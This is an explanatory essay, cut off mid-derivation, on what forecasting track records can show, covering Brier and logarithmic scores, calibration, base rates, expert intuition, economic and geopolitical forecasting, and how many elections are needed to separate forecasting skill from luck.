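# What forecasting track records can and cannot establish: recurring events and unique high-stakes ones

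## What does a forecasting track record measure?

A forecaster's track record consists of their probability forecasts whose outcomes are now known. By 1950, meteorologists at the US Weather Bureau were scoring track records of rain forecasts. Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, funded large tournaments that scored forecasts of elections, changes of leadership and international negotiations in the same kind of way.

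Some forecasters are much easier to check than others. Someone who forecasts the chance of rain in a city every morning has, after a year, 365 forecasts to compare with 365 outcomes. Suppose someone else gives a 30% chance that transformative AI (AI whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution) will arrive before 2040. That event has never happened, and the forecast will yield only one outcome, which may not be known until 2040. Anyone who trusts the AI forecaster because of a good track record is therefore relying on forecasts about other questions. How far the record justifies that trust depends on what it contains.

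### What can go into a record

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1, or a percentage, to a stated event, usually with a stated date. A resolved question is one whose outcome is known, so that forecasts on it can be scored. The requirements of a stated event and a known outcome each exclude many forecasts. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy looked for long-range forecasts it could check and found many that no one could mark right or wrong. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check, but a 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" can't be checked because nobody said what would count as one.

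Stating a probability vaguely damages a forecast as much as describing the event vaguely. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the Bay of Pigs plan of 1961. The US joint chiefs of staff put its chances at roughly 30% but told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance of success", which he allegedly took to mean better odds. If they had written "30%", Kennedy would have known what they thought, and somebody could have scored the forecast afterwards.

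### Calibration and discrimination

Forecasters are calibrated when about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) grouped 85 rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau by stated probability and compared them with how often it rained. It rained after only half of the forecasts that gave at least an 80% chance of rain. The forecasts were poorly calibrated but still useful, because it rained more often when the stated chance was higher.

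That second virtue is discrimination: giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. (Much of the literature calls it "resolution", which is confusing, because forecasters also speak of the resolution of a question when they mean that its outcome has become known. Calibration often appears as "reliability".)

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in some city. That 30% is the base rate, meaning how often events of a given kind have happened. A forecaster who looks it up and says 30% every morning will be almost perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts won't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) makes the general point that calibrated forecasts are not difficult to produce if they need carry no information.

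Calibration can also be corrected afterwards. A listener who notices that a forecaster's 80% predictions come true half the time can treat them as 50%. But the weather researchers Zhu and Ebert point out that no such statistical correction improves discrimination. If a forecaster gives the same chance of rain to days that turn out wet and days that turn out dry, changing the number won't distinguish the wet days from the dry ones.

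### Two scores, and why honesty pays under both

A single score that combines the two virtues has to meet one further demand. Forecasters who know how they will be marked may state something other than what they believe, which Brier called "hedging" or "playing the system". He proposed his score to take away the temptation. In the form now usual for yes-or-no questions it is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

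**Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²**

Here p is the stated probability, y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of forecasts. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Mellers and colleagues use the question of whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria at the end of 2016. A forecaster who gave 60% to his staying scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if he stays and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 if he goes. (Brier's original formula counted the errors on "rain" and on "no rain" separately and added them, so it ran from 0 to 2. Some tournaments still score that way, and their figures must be halved before anyone compares them with figures on the 0–1 scale.)

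The main alternative is the logarithmic score:

**Logarithmic score = (1/N) × Σ ln(probability given to what happened)**

It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. (Signs vary from author to author. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a standard treatment by Gneiting and Raftery (2005), treats scores as rewards to maximise, while most of the more recent literature, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), treats them as losses to minimise.)

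The two scores differ most in how heavily they penalize a confident mistake. A forecaster who gives 99% to something that then fails to happen gets −4.6 on the logarithmic score for that question. At 99.9% the score is −6.9, and at 100% it is minus infinity, so the forecaster's average stays at minus infinity no matter how many later forecasts succeed. The Brier score for the same three mistakes is nearly the same, at 0.98, 0.998 and 1.

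Both are proper scoring rules, scores on which a forecaster expects to do best by stating what he or she believes. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. Say that the forecaster believes the chance is q and announces p. With probability q the event happens and the penalty is (1 − p)²; otherwise it is p². The expected penalty is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term does not depend on what the forecaster announces. The first is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so announcing anything other than the honest probability q makes the expected score worse. For the logarithmic score, the expected value is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope in p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q. The curve bends downwards everywhere, so that point is the maximum.

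Not every scoring rule rewards honest forecasts. One seemingly natural rule gives forecasters a score equal to the probability they assigned to what happened. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance and says so expects a score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Saying 100% raises the expected score to 0.70, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Gneiting and Raftery describe this "linear score" as not proper "despite its intuitive appeal".

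### Taking a Brier score apart

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three parts:

**Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty of the outcomes**

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* sets out the calculation, which begins by grouping the forecasts by stated probability. Calibration error is the squared difference between each group's stated probability and the frequency with which its events happened, averaged over all forecasts. Discrimination is the squared difference between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, averaged in the same way. Uncertainty is the overall frequency multiplied by one minus that frequency. It depends only on the events and is highest, at 0.25, when half of them happen.

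A forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on 50 days, 40 of which are wet, and a 20% chance on another 50 days, 10 of which are wet. Both forecasts match how often it rained, so calibration error is 0. Half of all the days are wet, so the frequency in each group differs from the overall frequency by 0.3, and discrimination is 0.3² = 0.09. Uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The Brier score is 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16.

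Suppose three other people forecast the same 100 days. The first always says 50%. The second sorts the days as the 80/20 forecaster does but says 99% and 1%. The third gets the sorting backwards, saying 20% on the days when rain is likely and 80% on the days when it is unlikely.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
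| 80% / 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 | −0.50 |
| Always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.036 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.196 | −0.93 |
| 20% / 80% (backwards) | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.52 | −1.33 |

The always-50% forecaster is as well calibrated as the 80/20 forecaster, so the difference between their scores of 0.25 and 0.16 is entirely due to discrimination. The 99/1 forecaster separates wet days from dry ones just as well as the 80/20 forecaster and scores worse only because of overconfidence. In Siegert's version of the decomposition, calibration error is how much the score would improve if each stated probability were replaced with the frequency of rain on the days it was given. Discrimination is how much these corrected forecasts would beat a constant forecast of the overall frequency.

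The backwards forecaster gets full marks for discrimination too, oddly. Murphy's term measures how well the forecasts separate the days, whichever way round, and the reversal turns up as an enormous calibration error. (A listener who caught on could do very well by believing the opposite.)

In the last two columns, the 99/1 forecaster beats the one who always says 50% on the Brier score but loses on the logarithmic score. Both scores are proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. But the two scores penalise overconfidence differently, so which forecaster has the better record can depend on which score the organisers chose.

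### Easy questions flatter

In 1884 Lieutenant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps began issuing routine tornado forecasts for 18 regions. *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, a history by the US National Weather Service, counts 2,803 forecasts, 100 of which predicted tornadoes. Finley claimed that between 95.6% and 98.6% were accurate. He would have been right 98.2% of the time if he had always forecast "no tornadoes". Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, calls the episode a significant event in the history of checking forecasts.

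Using probabilities and a proper score does not solve this problem. Tornadoes occurred in about 1.8% of Finley's cases, so a forecaster who gave a 1.8% probability every time would have had a Brier score of about 0.018. That score is nine times better than the 80/20 rain forecaster's 0.16, yet it requires no knowledge of weather beyond one base rate. The World Meteorological Organization's guide, *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, warns that the rarer the event, the easier it is to get a good Brier score without any real skill.

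A score means very little on its own. A Brier score of 0.1 would be excellent for predicting coin flips but terrible for predicting tornadoes. Open Philanthropy notes that forecasters of sport or weather may score better than forecasters of new social movements or rare disasters only because their subject is more predictable. According to Gneiting and Raftery, rival forecasters' scores are directly comparable if they refer to exactly the same set of situations.

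Where no rival answered the same questions, a baseline can stand in for one. A baseline is a forecast that anybody could have made without effort, such as the base rate, or "no change" from the last observation. For the Brier score the usual measure of improvement over a baseline is

**Skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)**

The skill score is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts no better than the baseline, and negative for worse ones. With the overall frequency of rain as the baseline, the 80/20 forecaster has a skill score of 1 − 0.16/0.25 = 0.36.

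How skilled a forecaster appears depends a good deal on the baseline. Siegert tested a seasonal forecasting system on 27 European summers, using a score similar to the Brier score but designed for temperatures, where lower is again better. The system scored 0.138, which looks very good against the 0.22 scored by a baseline that forecast the long-run spread of summer temperatures every year. But European summers had been getting warmer, and a simple forecast based on the previous summer scored 0.18. The system's advantage over this baseline is only about half as large. Siegert recommends the stronger baseline whenever the data show a trend or persistence, to avoid overrating what the forecaster added.

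Track records are even harder to interpret when the questions cover many topics. The IARPA tournaments asked about topics ranging from regime change to infectious disease, and Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, observe that a base rate loses its meaning across such varied questions. The share of questions whose answer was "yes" depends mostly on how somebody worded them, whereas the share of rainy days is a fact about the climate. The main safeguard against unfair comparisons in those tournaments was that competitors had to answer the same questions on the same days. People who choose their own questions, as most pundits do, lack that safeguard.

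### Superforecasters and domain experts

The Good Judgment Project, the team that won the IARPA tournaments, gave the name "superforecasters" to the top 2% of its forecasters at the end of each year. They are generalists selected only for accuracy, mostly on short-term questions. Open Philanthropy puts the project's typical forecasting horizon at one to six months. A superforecaster can also be a domain expert, meaning someone with professional knowledge of the subject (a virologist on epidemics, for example), but a domain expert need not have a forecasting record.

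### From past scores to future ones

A Brier score of 0.16 over 100 days describes how accurate the forecasts were on those days, and nobody can dispute it unless the data contain errors. Inferring from the score that the forecaster will do well tomorrow requires further assumptions.

Using a track record to predict future accuracy relies on three assumptions. The first is that the result was not luck, which depends on the number of questions and how strongly their outcomes were correlated. The statistician Jolliffe, in *Estimation of uncertainty in verification measures*, complains that scores are commonly reported without any indication of their uncertainty. The second is that the forecaster's methods and effort have stayed the same. The third is that the new questions resemble the old ones in the ways that made the forecaster good at them. An average score can hide a failure of this third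 assumption because, according to the WMO guide, pooling unlike cases masks differences in performance and biases the result towards the most common conditions. A forecaster with an excellent yearly score may therefore be poor at predicting storms if there were few that year.

Researchers can test these assumptions when new questions of the same sort keep arriving. If the superforecasters had just been lucky, their scores would have slipped back towards the average the following year. Mellers and colleagues report that the superforecasters stayed highly accurate across hundreds of questions, year after year, which is good evidence that a high score in one such tournament predicts a high score in the next.

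Suppose a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of transformative AI before 2040 has also answered 300 resolved questions about elections and ceasefires, and has outscored every rival who answered the same ones. Trusting the 30% more because of this record requires assuming that whatever worked on those questions over a few months also works over many years on something that has never happened. None of the 300 outcomes is direct evidence for or against that assumption.

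## Why does practice make forecasters accurate in some fields and not in others?

Answering 300 questions about elections and ceasefires gives a forecaster plenty of practice, but practice doesn't always produce skill. A nurse in a neonatal intensive care unit can learn to spot infants with life-threatening infections before their blood tests come back positive, while a stock trader with as many years of experience usually can't learn to pick winning shares.

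Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to explain such differences between fields in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Klein had spent much of his career studying professionals with impressive intuitions, such as fire commanders, while much of Kahneman's work consisted of experiments in which people's intuitions went wrong. They expected to disagree about when to trust experts but found that they mostly agreed.

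### Valid cues and the chance to learn them

Both accept Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is a kind of recognition. A cue in the situation reminds the expert of information stored in memory, and that information provides the answer. This kind of skill can develop only if the environment contains valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to what happens next, and people have an adequate opportunity to learn them. Learning them takes prolonged practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

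The nurses had both reliable cues and the chance to learn them. At first they couldn't explain how they recognised sick infants, but researchers who questioned them about particular cases identified a range of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The trader lacks reliable cues, because if publicly available information could predict that a share would rise, buyers would already have pushed up its price. Fire commanders usually have both conditions, but Kahneman and Klein point out that a skyscraper fire with unexpected damage to the building's heat shielding might be beyond their skill. Such a fire may well have reliable cues, but the commanders have had no chance to learn them.

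An environment can have valid cues and still be highly uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but they learn to recognise favourable bets and so win money over time.

People can't tell from how confident they feel whether they have learned real cues. As a young man Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt he could predict how each new candidate would do. The feedback was clear, but it was a statistic about many candidates and didn't weaken his impression of the one in front of him.

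Skill can also vary between tasks within one profession. Auditors may be expert at judging accounts receivable and much worse at detecting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm. They add that financial professionals and intelligence analysts often get ample feedback on their short-term judgements, while feedback on their long-term ones is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Success at the short-term tasks then makes them overconfident about the long-term ones.

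### Kind and wicked environments

Forecasters can learn the wrong lesson even from prompt, clear feedback. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment "kind" if feedback accurately reflects how good the judgements were, and "wicked" if it misleads. His best-known example, which Kahneman and Klein retell, is an early 20th-century physician who often had a hunch that particular patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues. Because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he infected them, and his predictions kept coming true.

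The physician would have done very well on every score described in the previous section, because these scores compare forecasts with outcomes, regardless of what caused the outcomes.

A forecast can also prevent the event it predicts. Suppose an economist warns of a recession, the central bank cuts interest rates in response, and the recession never comes. The warning then looks like a false alarm on the economist's record, but an economist who learned from it to stop giving warnings would have learned the wrong lesson. Weather forecasters don't have this problem with rain, because their forecasts don't affect whether it falls.

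### Three fields compared

Weather, economics and geopolitics differ greatly in how many outcomes forecasters see, how long they wait for them, and how well past lessons still apply.

| | Number of outcomes | Delay | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | At least one a day for each place | About a day | The same physics applies every day, and climate changes slowly |
| Economic growth | One a year for each country | Up to two years | Policies, industries and the causes of recessions change |
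| Geopolitical tournaments | 100 to 150 questions a year | Mostly one to six months | Each question has its own actors and circumstances |

Rain forecasting comes closest to the conditions in which the nurses learned. The US National Weather Service has attached probabilities to its public rain forecasts since 1965, so its forecasters have had a constant supply of outcomes to learn from. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) reviewed results from operational and experimental programmes in the United States and concluded that forecasters could give well-calibrated probabilities both for rain and for the day's highest and lowest temperatures.

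Weather forecasters can give a credible interval for temperature, such as a 50% chance that tomorrow's high will fall between 18 and 22 degrees. Anyone can then check whether about half of their 50% intervals contain the actual high. Murphy and Winkler (1974) ran an experiment of this kind with working forecasters in *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*.

Good calibration is unusual. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report that when people are 90% confident in a prediction, they are typically right only about 70% of the time. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* reports some evidence that weather forecasters, expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers show little or no overconfidence. All three groups regularly learn the outcomes of what they judged.

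The overconfident rain forecasts in Brier's 1950 sample show that weather forecasters weren't always so good. Years of scored practice probably helped them improve, but they also gained computer models and satellites over the same period, so we can't tell from the calibration record alone how much of the improvement came from feedback.

Kahneman and Klein note that weather forecasters are better at routine predictions of temperature and precipitation than at predicting hail. The forecasters and their training are the same in both cases, but hail gives them less practice.

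### Economic forecasts

Economic forecasters also make the same kinds of forecast over and over. The Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia now runs, has collected predictions of US economic indicators since 1968. For some indicators, forecasters also give a probability for each range of possible values, such as inflation of 0 to 1% or 1 to 2%, according to the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics. Weather forecasters do well on this sort of question.

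Campbell and Moore, in *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2024), examined 16,559 of these forecasts. Their main result, as reported in the Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024), was that the forecasters were 53% confident on average but right 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right only about two-thirds of the time. They were too sure of whichever range they favoured, but the study found little evidence that they consistently expected the economy to do better than it did (*Psychology & Psychiatry Journal*, 2024).

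Marco Del Negro of the New York Fed analysed the same survey's forecasts from 1982 to 2022. According to Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024), he found the forecasters fairly accurate about the near term but overconfident about conditions a year or two away. The 53% and 23% are averages, so they may combine reasonable confidence about the next few months with much greater overconfidence about the following year.

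Company executives do no better with the stock market. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected more than 13,300 forecasts of market returns over ten years. Executives gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the actual return, but only 36% of the ranges did. Executives may be unable to learn to predict returns because share prices offer few valid cues. But they could still have learned to give wider ranges, and over ten years of surveys they mostly didn't.

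### Why economists miss recessions

Users of economic forecasts most want advance warning of recessions. An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, compared growth forecasts with actual growth in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. They defined a recession as any year in which output fell, and found 153 in 1,306 country-years. In April of the year before a recession, the average private forecast predicted a fall in output in only 5 of the 153 cases. By October of the recession year, it did so in 118. The International Monetary Fund's forecasts were almost identical.

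Those year-ahead April forecasts also included 8 false alarms, so they were right about whether there would be a recession in 1,150 of 1,306 cases, or 88.1%. Always predicting "no recession" would have been right in 1,153 cases, or 88.3%. Lieutenant Finley's tornado forecasts were likewise right less often than always predicting "no tornado" would have been.

This record shows very poor discrimination. An and colleagues found that early forecasts for years that turned out to be recessions were very close to the average forecast for all years. Forecasts for recession years and other years began to separate only around the middle of the year before. The record doesn't show that the economists were badly calibrated, because they were forecasting growth rates, not giving probabilities of recession. An economist who thinks there's a 12% chance of recession, which is about how often recessions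 occurred, will still usually forecast positive growth.

Forecasters' revisions point to another weakness. As a recession approached, they cut their growth forecasts in a series of small steps, so one cut made another more likely. If they had taken full account of each piece of bad news when it arrived, nobody could have predicted the next revision from the last one. An and colleagues suggest that forecasters may be reluctant to absorb news, good or bad. But they studied averages of many forecasters, and individuals may behave differently. *Forecaster (mis-)behavior* reports that professional forecasters revise their own predictions too much. It proposes that they are overconfident in their own information, and Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, reach a similar explanation. The average forecast can move slowly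 even when individual forecasters overreact, if they overreact to different information at different times.

Economists have decades of experience and publish forecasts regularly, but this practice has not made them well calibrated a year or more ahead or able to predict recessions. Several explanations are plausible.

Recessions happen often across the world, but an economist who forecasts for one country sees few of them in a career. Morningstar's *Can Economists Help Investors Avoid Recessions?* counts eight US recessions that the Philadelphia survey's economists eventually forecast, usually after the recession had begun. Those eight were spread over more than half a century, or about four or five in a thirty-year career. They also had different causes, including oil prices, high interest rates, a housing crash and a pandemic, so learning the warning signs of one might have done little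 to help an economist forecast the next.

The available data may also contain too few valid cues. An and colleagues considered two explanations for forecasters' failures. Forecasters may lack information, because statistics arrive late and models work poorly for unusual events, or they may lack incentives, because a false alarm would hurt their reputations more than a correct warning would help. An and colleagues lean towards lack of information, partly because forecasters also miss strong booms, which economists would have less reason to fear predicting. Even in December of a boom year, the average forecast was about 1.5 percentage points too low.

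Finally, forecasters learn little from ordinary feedback about how confident they should be. An economist who predicts growth of 2% and then sees growth of 1% learns that the prediction was a percentage point too high. To learn that 53% confidence was too high, the economist would have to gather dozens of past forecasts and count how many were right. Meteorologists have routinely done this since Brier's time, but an economist who never does it can stay overconfident for years without noticing.

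### Geopolitics and the "zero-validity" verdict

Kahneman and Klein are most pessimistic about share prices and long-term political forecasts, where they think the environment has, to a good approximation, "zero validity". Their main evidence is Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, published in 2005. Tetlock collected forecasts for fifteen years and found that highly educated specialists predicted long-term political events no better than untrained people who read newspapers. Kahneman and Klein infer that the specialists failed because large-scale history is too complex to forecast. In their example, the 20th century would have been very different if the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but nobody can say how it would have differed.

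Tetlock's comparison shows that the specialists gained no advantage from their expertise, but not that their forecasts, or the newspaper readers', were no better than chance. It also doesn't show that political events lack valid cues, because these experts may not have had a proper chance to learn any. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), including Tetlock, note in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* that the experts had no incentives for accuracy, no training in using probabilities, little practice and no timely, unambiguous feedback.

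The Good Judgment Project supplied all four between 2011 and 2015. It also tested training in randomised experiments, and *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes them. Volunteers completed a set of psychological tests, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to a training course or a control group. The course took less than an hour. Its main advice was to begin with comparison classes, meaning similar past cases that give a base rate. It also covered averaging different estimates, using statistical models and watching for common biases. Each year both groups forecast events such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date.

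The table gives each group's average Brier score, halved to fit the 0–1 scale used in the previous section.

| Tournament year | Control group | Trained in probability | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.195 | 0.17 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.175 | 7% |

In the first year, a third group learned to think through scenarios instead, and improved by 11%. The researchers merged the two courses the following year. An improvement of 6 to 12% is modest, but it's impressive for an hour of training, especially since the effects lasted through a nine-month tournament. The comparison isn't perfect, because Chang and colleagues left out everyone who answered 30 questions or fewer, and weak forecasters may have dropped out at different rates in the two groups. But training helped in all four years, so dropout is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

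Training also made forecasters less overconfident. Moore and colleagues analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made over three years. On average, their confidence exceeded their accuracy by only 3 percentage points, and by 1 point among those who had both received training and worked in teams. The economists' 30-point gap comes from a different kind of question, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the kind of question is unlikely to explain all of such a large difference.

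It is less certain which parts of the training improved accuracy. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick a box to show which principle they had used. Forecasts that relied on comparison classes were the most accurate, and the principles drawn from political science brought no measurable benefit. But forecasters chose the principles themselves, so the better forecasters may have preferred comparison classes. Such self-reports can mislead. For example, forecasts that mentioned a post-mortem had the worst scores, probably because people hold post-mortems after getting something wrong.

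Chang and colleagues compared newcomers with people who had taken part in an earlier year, and found that a year's experience by itself brought no significant improvement. Lessons from one set of political questions might not carry over easily to the next. The comparison may also have hidden a benefit from practice, because the project moved its new superforecasters into a separate group after each year, leaving the returning veterans without their best members.

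Forecasters who updated their forecasts more often scored better. Chang and colleagues attribute this to concentrated practice, but frequent updating also lets people use newer information. Someone who changes a forecast the day after a ceasefire collapses will score better even if their forecasting skill hasn't improved.

These results qualify the "zero-validity" verdict but don't overturn it. Training improved accuracy in all four tournaments, which chance can't explain, so there must be some valid cues for forecasting politics a few months ahead. But Kahneman and Klein were writing about long-term forecasts, and the tournaments included almost no long-term questions.

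### When there are too few cases to learn from

If cues are weak but cases are plentiful, forecasters can use a formula instead of their own judgement. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared expert judgement with simple statistical rules. The rules were more accurate in 63 studies, the experts were more accurate in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. Formulas detect weak regularities that people miss, and they apply them consistently. But building a formula requires a set of similar cases, a reliable measure of the outcome and conditions that aren't likely to change. Forecasters of rare events usually have none of these.

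Personal experience is a poor guide to rare events even when it is accurate. Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev, in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), asked people to choose between pairs of gambles. Some read the possible payoffs and their probabilities. Others pressed buttons to sample the outcomes, as many times as they wished, before choosing. People who read the probabilities tended to give rare outcomes too much weight, while those who sampled gave them too little.

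Much of the reason is that people can practice for years without seeing a rare event. Someone who draws ten times from a gamble with a 10% chance of an unusual payoff has a 35% chance of never seeing that payoff (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Similarly, if a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, about three-quarters of people who work for thirty years will not see it during their careers (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74), so they can't learn from experience that the risk was 1% and not zero.

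Forecasters who have seen few cases can learn from other people's experience. An American economist who has lived through four recessions can study the 153 that An and colleagues collected. The larger sample gives a much steadier estimate of how often recessions occur, but that estimate applies to the United States only if recessions in Argentina and South Korea are similar enough to American ones. The more cases the economist adds, the less alike they are likely to be, so the estimate can be precise but wrong for the United States.

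March, Sproull and Tamuz, in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), consider what organisations can do when they have no more cases to learn from, even from elsewhere. One option is to study a single event in greater depth, from many points of view. A thorough investigation of one air crash can uncover dozens of contributing causes. But investigators can usually construct several convincing explanations from the same details, and they have no second crash to help them choose.

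People can also learn from near misses. Airlines have far more near-collisions than collisions, so studying near misses provides many more cases. But as March and his colleagues point out, a near-collision supports two opposite lessons, because it shows both how close the planes came to disaster and that the pilots managed to avoid it.

Counting near misses doesn't settle which lesson is right. Suppose an airline has had 50 near-collisions and no collisions. If one near-collision in 100 ends in disaster, the chance of getting through all 50 safely is about 61%. If one in 1,000 does, the chance is about 95%. A clean record is likely in both cases, even though the risk is ten times as high in the first. Near misses help show where the danger lies, but without some actual collisions they are of little use for estimating how large it is.

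People also interpret near misses to suit themselves. In 1988 Tetlock asked experts on the Soviet Union whether it would still exist in 1993. The blog post *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence* reports that those who were at least 80% certain of their answer were right only 45% of the time. Many who were wrong said they had been almost right, because the 1991 coup against Gorbachev could have saved communism. Experts who had been right very rarely admitted they had been almost wrong. If forecasters count near misses only when they were wrong, bad forecasters can explain away their poor records.

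Forecasters can also practice by imagining events that haven't happened. Armed forces do this in exercises, and so do fire commanders, who according to Kahneman and Klein have probably imagined many more fires than they have fought. In Klein's "premortem", a team describes its plan and then supposes that it has ended in disaster. Each member spends two minutes writing down reasons why, and the group collects them. People think of more criticisms when they treat failure as certain, and they find it easier to voice doubts that a committed team would normally suppress.

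People can imagine as many practice cases as they want, but the cases all come from what they already believe. A fire commander who has seen hundreds of real fires will probably imagine fires that behave much like them. People who imagine a kind of disaster that has never occurred have no similar events to draw on. Two teams could easily imagine quite different disasters and have no outcomes to check which were more likely.

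## How many resolved forecasts does it take to tell skill from luck?

The website FiveThirtyEight favoured the winners of the US presidential elections of 2008, 2012 and 2020, and the loser in 2016. Someone who flipped a coin before each election would have a 31% chance of picking at least three of the four winners.

Presidential elections have clear results, plenty of polls and many competing forecasters, but there is only one every four years. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculated how long it would take to find out who is good at forecasting them. (The paper is a preprint from August 2024, and no journal seems to have published it since.)

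### Waiting for the better forecaster to pull ahead

Grimmer and colleagues first compare a forecaster who only names the winner of each election with a pundit who flips a coin. They assume that the forecaster has the same chance of being right every time, that the pundit's guesses are independent of the forecaster's, and that the results of successive elections are independent of each other. All three assumptions make skill easier to detect. They then ask how many elections are needed for the forecaster to have a 95% chance of calling more winners than the pundit.

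A forecaster who is right 75% of the time, as FiveThirtyEight was over those four elections, has a 0.75 × 0.5 = 37.5% chance of being ahead of a coin-flipper after one election and a 0.25 × 0.5 = 12.5% chance of being behind. Otherwise the two are level. The chance of being ahead reaches 95% only after 24 elections, or 96 years.

| Forecaster is right | Elections needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 6 | 24 |
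| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

As a rough rule, halving the forecaster's advantage over the coin quadruples the wait.

Forecasters who give probabilities can be even harder to tell apart. Suppose the favourite has an 89% chance of winning each presidential election, which was FiveThirtyEight's final figure for Joe Biden in 2020. A perfectly calibrated forecaster always says 89%, and a rival always says 85%. Grimmer and colleagues find that the better forecaster needs 647 elections, or 2,588 years, to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score. The same forecaster needs only seven elections against a rival who always says 50%.

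The 89% forecaster gains 0.15² − 0.11² = 0.0104 on the rival each time the favourite wins and loses 0.89² − 0.85² = 0.0696 each time there is an upset, so one upset cancels the gains from nearly seven ordinary elections. The 89% forecaster is therefore ahead only if favourites have won more than 87% of the time. Their true rate is 89%, but it takes hundreds of elections before the observed rate is reliably above 87%.

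The paper reports the same waiting times for average absolute error as for the Brier score, which looks like a mistake. By the formula in its appendix, the 89% forecaster would be ahead whenever favourites had won more than half the time, and three elections would be enough for a 95% chance of that. Even so, absolute error doesn't find the better forecaster faster, because it amounts to the improper "linear score" described earlier, and a forecaster who always said 100% would beat both of them.

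### Why 50 states are not 50 tests

Each presidential election consists of 56 separate contests, in the states, the District of Columbia and a few congressional districts, but it provides far fewer than 56 tests of skill because most states are never in doubt. The forecasting group Split Ticket (2024) reported that it missed only 3 of the 56 in 2024. Anyone who assumed that every contest would go the same way as in 2020 would have missed only 6.

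Even the close states don't provide separate tests, because forecasts tend to go wrong in many of them at once. In 2024 Kamala Harris lost Wisconsin by 0.8 points, Michigan by 1.4 and Pennsylvania by 2.1. Prospect's *US election 2024* (2024) calculates that if she had done 1.1 points better in every state, and Donald Trump 1.1 points worse, she would have won by 270 electoral votes to 268. A single polling error of that size, shared across the states, can make a forecaster who relies on polls get all three wrong.

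Grimmer and colleagues give a formula for how much the correlation matters. Suppose a forecaster calls the winner in N states in each of T elections. Let σ² be the variance of a single call (scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong), and let ρ be the correlation between calls in any two states in the same election. Then

**Variance of measured accuracy = σ²(1 − ρ)/(N × T) + σ²ρ/T**

The smaller this variance, the more precisely the record measures the forecaster's accuracy. Adding states shrinks the first term but not the second, which shrinks only with more elections.

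The formula also gives the effective sample size, the number of independent outcomes that would carry as much information as the correlated ones. For n states in a single election, the variance is

σ²(1 − ρ)/n + σ²ρ = (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

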